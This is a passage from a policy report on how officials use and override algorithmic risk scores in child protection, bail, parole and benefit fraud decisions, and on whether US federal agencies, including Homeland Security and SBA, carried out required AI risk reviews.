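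What people are accountable for probably matters too. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer's views and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. If a caseworker is held accountable only for the fraudulent cases she clears, more accountability would just lead her to confirm more flags.

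A less familiar remedy is to give the person and the AI different parts of the job. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and then a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, and the average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to rely on. The 2026 analysis had more examples, and dividing the work was associated with better results than people alone and than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. For a benefit claim, software might compare bank records with declared income while the caseworker phones the claimant to ask about a large deposit. The caseworker would then add information that the model doesn't have, instead of guessing whether its score is right.

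### From the laboratory to the office

Experiments may exaggerate how uncritically officials accept AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four without it, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Where experts did such tasks and still showed the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the nine studies paid anonymous online workers, who had little reason to try hard, to do tasks such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. Caseworkers can also do things that most experiments don't allow, such as phoning the claimant or asking a colleague.

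Other differences point the opposite way. The nonprofit caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question and had no queue of clients, no savings target and no consequences for a wrong answer. Some received wrong advice on nearly half of the questions, which should have made it easier to become suspicious. An official who has seen a hundred good recommendations in a row has less reason to be suspicious. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better, so a more accurate system can lead to worse joint decisions.

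Most experiments also last only a single session, whereas habits form over months. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation that combined a randomised trial of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles with a 14-week pilot in real work. The chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, but in practice staff tended to use it less over time, which researchers can't predict from a trial in which everyone sees the advice.

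Laboratory results are better for choosing between two designs than for predicting how many errors a particular office will miss. If several experiments find that hiding the AI's score until the caseworker has decided works better than a warning, it is reasonable to try that first. How often officials overrule a system in real cases depends on caseloads, managers and what happens to officials who make mistakes.

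An agency can estimate how often its own staff catch errors by planting simulated ones in their queue, as the EDPS suggests. Suppose the fraud agency plants 50 false flags among its real ones over several months, and its caseworkers catch 30. Their true rate of catching such errors is then plausibly anywhere between 46% and 72%. That range is wide, but it reflects how the agency's own staff perform under their usual workload, provided they can't tell which files are planted.

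## What happens when officials can overrule the system in real cases?

Agencies can count how often officials overrule a system in real cases, but it is much harder to find out whether the officials were right, because nobody sees what would have happened after the other decision. The best field studies get around this by using accidents or randomization, such as a software fault that produced wrong scores or the random assignment of cases.

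### How often officials depart from the score

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. Her risk level determines her protection, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure, and officials put it at about 95% in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. These two later sources may be repeating the 2014 result.

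The figure for RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons use to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend, is less reliable because it is an official's estimate rather than a published count. Staff interview each inmate every six months and enter risk factors into a program, which rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 "validators" then decide whether the rating fits. The ratings inform decisions about parole, short leave and transfers. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more".

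In Poland, the rules made it difficult for officials to change the system's profile of an unemployed person, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, reports that from 2014 to 2019, job centre staff interviewed unemployed people at a computer, which scored each answer from 0 to 8 and assigned the person a profile. The profile determined what help the person could get. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG.

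In a government evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. A clerk who left a profile unchanged may therefore still have thought it was wrong. Any override rate from Poland would reflect the rules more than the clerks' trust in the algorithm.

### Why a low rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping

If the system is right in 95% of cases, an official who corrects every mistake will overrule it only 5% of the time. An official who overrules cases at random could have the same rate, but would mostly reverse correct decisions.

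For decisions with two options, let *a* be the system's accuracy, *o* the share of cases in which officials override it, and *q* the share of those overrides that are right. Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so:

final accuracy = a + o(2q − 1)

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and officials override it in 50 of 1,000 cases. If every override corrects an error, accuracy rises to 95%. If officials choose the cases at random, about 45 of the overrides will be mistakes and accuracy will fall to about 86%. The override rate is 5% either way, so it can't be used to tell whether overrides improve accuracy. It only limits the possible improvement, because officials who override 5% of cases can't correct more than 5% of them.

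That limit can matter, because changing 5% of ratings leaves little room for human judgement to make up for a tool as imprecise as RisCanvi. The only official performance figures, from 2014, show that it rated 77% of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, but also 43% of those who didn't. A later study calculated that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended. Among 1,000 inmates, the tool would have rated about 470 as medium or high risk, and about 385 of these would not have reoffended. Validators who changed 5% of the ratings could have corrected 50 at most. Some of the 385 probably did look dangerous at the time, so validators could not have spotted every one of these ratings as a mistake. The department has also adjusted the tool since 2014.

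Overrides can also raise accuracy when caseworkers have no skill at choosing which decisions to overrule. The fraud agency's model is right about four in ten of the claims it flags. If caseworkers released 150 of January's 500 flagged claims at random, about 90 releases would be right and 60 wrong, and accuracy on the flagged claims would rise from 40% to 46%. To show that its caseworkers choose better than chance, the agency would need evidence that clearly more than 60% of their releases are right.

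It would also help to know what officials would have decided without the score. Two people who read the same file often agree, even when neither has seen the other's answer. In Catalonia, the staff's own assessments go into the rating, so officials who agree with it are partly agreeing with their colleagues.

The evidence on VioGén's mistakes is disturbing but hard to interpret. The Star reports that about 8% of women whom the tool put at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, later reported further harm. Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scored negligible or low. A low score therefore didn't guarantee safety, but these figures don't show how many of the 55 scores an attentive officer would have raised, or whether the tool ranked women badly. For example,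 if four in five of all the women assessed had negligible or low scores, then 55 deaths out of 98 would mean that women with higher scores were more likely to be killed, despite any extra protection they got.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The clearest evidence that officials can resist a system's mistakes comes from a fault in child protection software. Screeners at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or above, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

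For part of the period that followed, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about families, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because screeners had no choice about those.

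Screeners used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. They chose about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more high-risk calls and fewer low-risk ones. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those in the second, which suggests that the screeners had picked out families who needed help. For calls where investigation should have been mandatory, the investigation rate was about the same however low the displayed score was.

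Screeners were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they treated inflated scores much as they treated accurate ones. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. This is the more relevant finding for a benefit office, because the fraud model's typical harm is a false alarm.

Screeners protected many children from the fault while it continued, but they may not have known that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records in a separate system, where the facts were correct. A screener who relied on the call and those records would have ended up closer to the true score without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted the display and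 stopped checking the records.

### A randomised trial of a child protection score

Whereas the Allegheny study looked back at an unplanned fault, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the latest reports and decided which families to investigate. For a random half of households only, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the chance that the agency would take the child into foster care within two years.

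The model used information about a family's past but not the new allegation. It could give a high score to a child whose family had a long record, even when the report described nothing that the law counts as abuse. It could also give a low score to a child with no record despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Before the trial, workers practised on examples so that they wouldn't decide on the score alone.

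Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records, which neither the model nor the teams had used. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about three fewer per 100 children. If the score made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5% threshold. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not how to combine them. The evidence for a benefit is therefore good but not overwhelming.

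The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they didn't get this result by obeying the score. But they made better choices about whom to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom the teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm. When the teams had the score, they wrote more in their notes about who had custody, about siblings, and about what had changed since earlier reports. This suggests that the score summarised the family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

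The results on disparities are promising but uncertain. Gaps in harm between girls and boys, Hispanic and other children, Black and other children, and poorer and better-off children all shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. However, only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

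The trial compared workers with and without a score, so it tested whether the algorithm helps workers. It could not directly test whether workers improve on the algorithm, because the law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that group's results by assuming that the algorithm would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, workers with the score seemed to do slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The algorithm alone would also have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the score did.

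A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), also favours giving people a score. It covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. The trial found no evidence that racial gaps widened. In Northampton the benefit came with more action on high scores, while the Colorado teams used the score mainly as a prompt to consider other factors.

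The effect may not last. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied roughly 130,000 decisions about individuals in another county, in the western United States. For technical reasons, teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Morning teams investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the difference was modest, didn't extend to higher-risk reports, and faded after the first months. Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado tool, so neither study is fully independent. Other research on these tools is mixed, and in some counties more poor families came under investigation.

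### Bail hearings: two tools and two verdicts

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave court commissioners a score and a recommendation of either release without a deposit or cash bail in half of hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that commissioners moved modestly towards the advice. For people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners ordered release without a deposit in 45% of cases when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't.

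The score changed little else. People committed new crimes before trial in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and the score had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score was a poor predictor of risk. They also estimate that bail affects the behaviour of only about 5% of people arrested. If that is right, even perfect overrides would barely change these outcomes.

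The rate at which officials agree with a tool can be a misleading measure of its influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's interim data to compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in both halves of the trial. The judge decided as the tool recommended in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation, and in about 75% when shown it. An agency that had only the second figure might think its officials were following the tool in three out of four cases, when the tool had changed about one decision in twenty.

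The recommendation didn't make decisions more accurate. Used alone, it would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. When the judge departed from the advice, it was mostly to be more lenient, which protected people from a weak tool. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of these data covered only one judge, so the result may reflect that judge as much as judges in general.

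Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's decisions with the algorithm's at the same level of leniency. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had released its own lowest-risk 80%. They couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

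Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15%. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

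The override rate would not have distinguished good judges from bad ones, because both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar years of experience, though the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when they set bail, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to news that a different defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable benefit.

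### Uneven overrides in Kentucky, and stricter ones in Georgia

Overrides can also spread a tool's benefits unevenly. In June 2011, Kentucky judges who already saw risk scores began to receive recommendations too, but only for defendants below a certain score, according to the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (*Algorithmic Help*, 2023). Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used this cut-off to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. It added little to what judges already knew about the defendant from the score, but it let them point to official advice if a person they released committed a crime.

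This made Kentucky's judges more lenient, but Albright found in an earlier version of the study that the recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of this research, the gap widened because judges in whiter counties followed the advice more, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, followed the tool to a similar extent for Black and white children and in poorer and richer neighbourhoods.

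Overrides appear to have worked in Georgia's parole service. Its algorithm scored people leaving prison from 1 to 10 and recommended a level of supervision. Officers overrode the recommendation for 26% of the 8,352 people with scores close to a change of level, choosing stricter supervision for 1,254 and lighter supervision for 941. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, estimated the effects from differences between officers, whom they treated as randomly assigned. Stricter overrides reduced reoffending, and lenient ones had no significant effect.

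This doesn't necessarily mean the officers chose well, because a stricter override brings more supervision, which might have reduced reoffending just as much if the officers had picked people at random. If the lenient overrides caused no extra crime, the officers saved resources without making the public less safe, although finding no significant effect doesn't prove there was none. Powell worked for the agency that supplied the data.

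### What separates good overrides from bad ones

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they create a false sense of security. Officials do better in the field studies than he suggests, at least in child protection. But the studies still give good reason to accept his proposal that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Judges' overrides were mostly harmful in one city, while a judge deciding independently in a county elsewhere did better than the tool.

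Overruling the system helps most when officials have relevant information that it lacks. Allegheny's screeners had heard the call, the Colorado teams knew the new allegation, and the better judges drew on facts about defendants' lives. The Colorado agency kept the current allegation out of the model partly to remind workers that their own expertise mattered. But the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had extra facts, and their decisions got worse when they used them. A benefit agency would need to work out which facts predict an honest claim, perhaps a documented redundancy payment, and which only seem significant, such as a nervous manner on the phone.

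A person's advantage over a tool also depends on how good the tool is, as the experiments with birds and hotel reviews suggested. Dane County's score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones, so officials did little harm by departing from it.

The time reviewers have for each case probably matters, though none of these studies varied it. The benefit of the Colorado score came almost entirely from complicated reports, including the quarter that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. Teams talk longer about harder cases, so this can't show that extra time improves decisions, but it suggests that people add most in cases that can't be settled quickly. An agency that halves the time for each file may lose the judgement it kept caseworkers to provide.

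Requiring officials to justify an override is more popular than the evidence warrants. Allegheny's screeners overrode about a third of "mandatory" investigations even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so the requirement didn't stop them from using their judgement. But nobody compared their decisions with those of screeners who needed no approval, and the extra step may help explain why they still investigated more than half of the calls that the tool had marked by mistake. Kentucky's judges seem to have valued a recommendation because it shielded them from blame. Requiring reasons only from officials who disagree with the system gives them another motive to agree. The fraud agency could instead ask caseworkers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the system.

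Outside pressure can change how often officials follow a system without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little. The study looked at competitive elections, and a supervisor who reads files carefully might have a different effect.

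The feedback officials already get can mislead them. A judge hears about the released defendant who commits a violent crime but not about the many detained people who would have caused no trouble. The weaker judges' reaction to a single shocking arrest is an example of this. Regularly giving judges figures on how their own overrides turned out might help correct the problem, but none of these studies tested that. A fraud caseworker would also get one-sided feedback unless the agency investigated some of the claims she released.

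The Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, and discussion may have helped them. Larger teams seemed to reduce some disparities more than smaller ones, but Grimon and Mills couldn't establish that larger teams prevented more harm. The county also hadn't assigned team sizes at random.

Most of this evidence comes from child protection and criminal justice, so it may not fully apply to benefit and tax offices. A fraud caseworker may have only a bank statement, while a child protection screener has a caller describing a bruise. The model also chose the people the fraud caseworker examines.

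Allegheny's screeners had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who had never worked without a score, would resist wrong scores equally well. An agency could test this by putting the same simulated errors in the queues of new and long-serving staff.

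## Do agencies carry out the reviews they owe?

The best evidence comes from the United States. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to every high-impact AI system or stop using it. These practices include an impact assessment with an independent review, monitoring for harm, and a way to appeal. Agencies' public AI use inventories have fields for these practices, so outsiders can see what an agency claims to have done.

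The deadline is a better test of whether agencies have prepared than of whether they carry out periodic reviews, because M-25-21 sets no dates for those reviews. But an agency that struggles to finish an impact assessment or arrange one independent review will probably struggle to carry out regular reviews.

Agencies' inventories mostly contain completed fields, which prove only that someone filled in a form. To confirm that a review took place, an outsider would need something like a dated report and the reviewer's name. To judge whether the reviewer was competent, the outsider would also need to know what the reviewer tested, on how many cases, and what they found.

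### The April deadline

FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and also read the updated inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine safeguard fields for each use |
| Labor | 1 | Reported every practice in place, and any use that fell short paused or discontinued |
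| NASA | 1 | Reported safeguards in place, but its inventory listed the independent review as not completed and monitoring protocols as in progress |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Some practices in place, with no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed, after reclassifying another use | Some requirements not yet met |
| Energy | None deployed, after reclassifying two | Minimum practices no longer required for those two |
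| General Services Administration | Not stated | Published an inventory late, without risk levels |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Not updated | No updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do, with nine fields to fill in for each of 90 high-impact uses, or 810 answers in all. Those uses include software that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams. The number of answers does not show how good the reviews were. NASA's entry contradicts the agency's own spokesperson, whose statement suggested that NASA had finished.

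NASA lacked the independent review, which agencies have had trouble with before. By December 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety under that year's rule, and 206 received extensions of up to a year. Independent evaluation was among the practices for which agencies most often requested more time, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a federal web page. Qualified reviewers may be scarce, or programme offices may put off the step they control least.

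The one waiver in use that FedScoop described also covered independent review. The Department of Energy granted it for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Most agencies never mentioned waivers, but this isn't strong evidence that they complied, since an agency doesn't need a waiver for a system it reclassifies as not high-impact.

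Some reclassifications may well be correct. One of the two that Energy changed was Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, which many employees could use without basing decisions about anyone's rights on it. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. An agency that labelled everything high-impact out of caution in January could reasonably have corrected some labels in April. But an agency should explain why it changed a label in the same month that the label started to create work.

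Government shutdowns are the best excuse for the delays. One closed much of the government for 43 days in 2025, and by early April 2026 Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for about seven weeks. Together they took up about a quarter of the year the department had to comply. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, replied that everyone had known the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. Homeland Security also kept adding AI tools during this period, so the shutdowns seem to have delayed the safeguards more than deployment.

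### Homeland Security and Mobile Fortify

Auditors had been finding gaps in Homeland Security's records for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, including Homeland Security's, were incomplete or inaccurate. In a later audit, GAO found that the department didn't verify whether the systems it listed were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not. The department's inspector general found that officials had left 66 uses out of the public inventory without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

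The department's inventory of 28 January 2026 listed 238 uses of AI, 55 of them classed as high-impact. In *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, Hendrix (2026) found that the risk management fields appeared to be more than 80% empty. The department didn't owe risk management safeguards for the other 183 uses (77%), which could account for nearly all of the empty fields, so the entries for individual tools are better evidence of whether it carried out the reviews it owed.

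The most contentious of these tools is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents use to photograph people's faces and search government records for a match. It can also search for fingerprints. The databases it searches hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using the app in May 2025.

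FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that eight months later, ICE still hadn't finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring protocols. It also had no fail-safe to limit serious harm and no process for contesting a match. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the independent evaluation was unfinished too. These gaps didn't yet breach the deadline, which was two months away, but they left people with no established way to challenge the app. Hendrix cites a case in which the app misidentified the same woman twice during a raid, although ICE had called its results "definitive".

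ICE and CBP also relied on old paperwork. According to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), an internal analysis found that the app required a privacy impact assessment. Privacy officers still decided that existing documents were sufficient, including one about an older enforcement database. A reviewer can learn little from a database assessment about what happens when agents point a phone at strangers in the street.

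ICE put another high-impact tool into use that January, one that scored job applicants' CVs. Its pre-deployment testing was still in progress.

In February, GAO found that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. An inventory can be complete even when safeguards don't exist yet, because an agency can fill in the field for a safeguard by writing "in progress".

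### The revised inventory of July 2026

Homeland Security posted a revised inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had now generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses.

ICE now says it has established sufficient monitoring protocols for Mobile Fortify, but it gave no error rate or monitoring results. EconoTimes notes that ICE doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the app's matching models, because CBP operates the matching systems. ICE's reviewers therefore depend on another agency's tests, which may not reflect the conditions in which ICE agents take photographs.

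Elsewhere in the inventory, CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the answers about safeguards that it had published in January. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this possibly the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

ICE moved its licence plate tool back to a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress". ICE didn't explain how a tool already in operation qualified for OMB's exemption for small, time-limited pilots.

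Other changes were more encouraging. The department explained in writing why it downgraded a visa database, saying that officers use it to search for applicants' data and that its outputs aren't a principal basis for any decision. It also upgraded one tool, an airport security system called Answer Engine, to high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked appeals as "not applicable". Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

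Bowman praised ICE's entry for a translation tool as a model of good disclosure for its detail. The entry also showed that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025, a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

ICE retired two high-impact tools, the CV scorer and the Hurricane Score. It retired the CV scorer only months after launch. The Hurricane Score had been used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely non-citizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. Reviews could have led to these retirements, but so could cost, poor results or bad publicity. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE in the way it intended, but the public record doesn't establish why ICE retired either tool.

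The record is equally unclear about what happened between April and July. OMB's rule required ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify on 3 April if the missing practices weren't in place. Anyone stopped by an agent in May had no way to find out whether ICE had completed the practices in time and published late, or was still using the app without them.

In October 2026, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. They argued that the public can't assess the risks of particular systems from so little detail. GAO had used a much easier test, checking whether the January inventory contained the required information.

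The written rules for one internal check have also become weaker. Homeland Security's chief privacy officer used to be responsible for ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections. FedScoop reports that under the directive that took effect in September, the officer only has to ensure that AI complies with them. The older duty gave the officer more reason to ask whether a lawful system was gradually weakening privacy.

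### Deciding that a system needs no review

In its January inventory, Homeland Security kept 55 AI uses in the high-impact category and decided that 49 others, which OMB presumes to be high-impact, were not. Health and Human Services rated only two of nearly 450 uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, and downgraded several that it had previously placed in a higher category.

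The usual argument is that the AI only supports a person who makes the decision. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) made this argument most fully in its August 2026 memo on AI hiring tools. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) explains that OPM requires more than a human's presence. The official must independently review the supporting data, evaluate the reasoning and adopt the result, so that the decision has its own justification.

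OPM was responding to "overly cautious" agencies that, its chief information officer Adam Starr wrote, had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Drafting a job announcement, for example, doesn't need a full impact assessment. Anex-Ries thought the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions, but objected that it left out tools that summarise and recommend individual applicants.

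The objection is strong because OPM's reasoning depends on how officials behave. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, discriminatory advice swayed professionals who made the final choice themselves. An agency could test whether its own hiring officials review applicants independently. But once it assumes that they do, it no longer has to follow the practices that might show that they don't.

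An AI output can influence a decision without being its principal basis. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls it a myth that people can review an AI output without being influenced by it, and that may be true. But judges in Dane County who saw a recommendation mostly decided as they would have without it.

Froude's example of border surveillance towers is more persuasive. The towers alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. Homeland Security says the system isn't high-impact because it only gives alerts. But agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. They can use their own judgement when they arrive, but not about places where the towers gave no alert. The fraud agency's caseworkers are in the same position with claims that the model didn't flag.

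### A fraud model that nobody listed

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although the requirements date back to 2020. The inventory listed no high-impact uses. Officials couldn't determine why there were no earlier inventories, and cited missing documentation and staff turnover, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SBA had paused all its AI in March 2025 while it revised its policies, and in April 2026 it still allowed only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

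Then, in September, SBA's inspector general found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so its count of zero is almost no evidence that it had none. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA had signed a $300,000 fraud prevention contract with the software company Palantir in January, and announced in July that it was expanding the work.

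The inspector general believed that SBA's model was high-impact. SBA's managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent and OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. The managers needed a good argument against that presumption, and the inspector general's account doesn't include one. They might have had a better case for treating the model as a small, time-limited pilot.

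SBA explained that it had spent the past year on basic technology, such as networks and cloud computing. It agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for identifying high-impact uses and an inventory update at least once a year. The governance board that should have been overseeing this work hadn't yet met.

### Did the deadline change anything?

The deadline probably changed what agencies did, though it is hard to say how much. Around that time, Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, and NASA removed uses that didn't meet the requirements. Labor said it had paused or discontinued any uses that fell short. FedScoop found that several agencies added detail to their inventories in the same month, while some removed the high-impact label.

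Agencies also seem to be doing more of the required work than in 2024. That year, they obtained extensions for about nine in ten of the uses they had identified as affecting rights or safety. In 2026, Veterans Affairs alone reported on the required practices for 90 uses. The categories differ slightly between the two years, however, and the agencies wrote these answers themselves, so the work may be less complete than they report.

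Nobody can show how many of these systems agencies would have retired or documented without the deadline. Homeland Security's delay also suggests that the deadline worked best on agencies already willing to comply.

### Audits in the Netherlands and Australia

Auditors can demand documents, so they can learn more than someone reading an inventory. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms in detail and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police, for example, used an algorithm to predict where crimes would occur but hadn't checked it for bias. Nine algorithms are too few to estimate a national rate, and the auditors didn't choose them at random.

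For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the same court asked 70 organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems. The organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and only about 5% of all the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. These answers came from the organisations themselves, which had little reason to exaggerate their failings.

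Australia's national auditor found a similar gap at the tax office. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) reported that 74% of the AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment, though the office's own policy required one. The audit covered one agency and predates the 12-month rule in Australia's current policy.

US inspectors could check agencies' answers the same way, without examining every system. For example, an inspector could choose 10 of Veterans Affairs' 90 uses at random and ask for the independent reviewer's report on each. If 18 of the 90 had no report, the inspector would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one of those 18.

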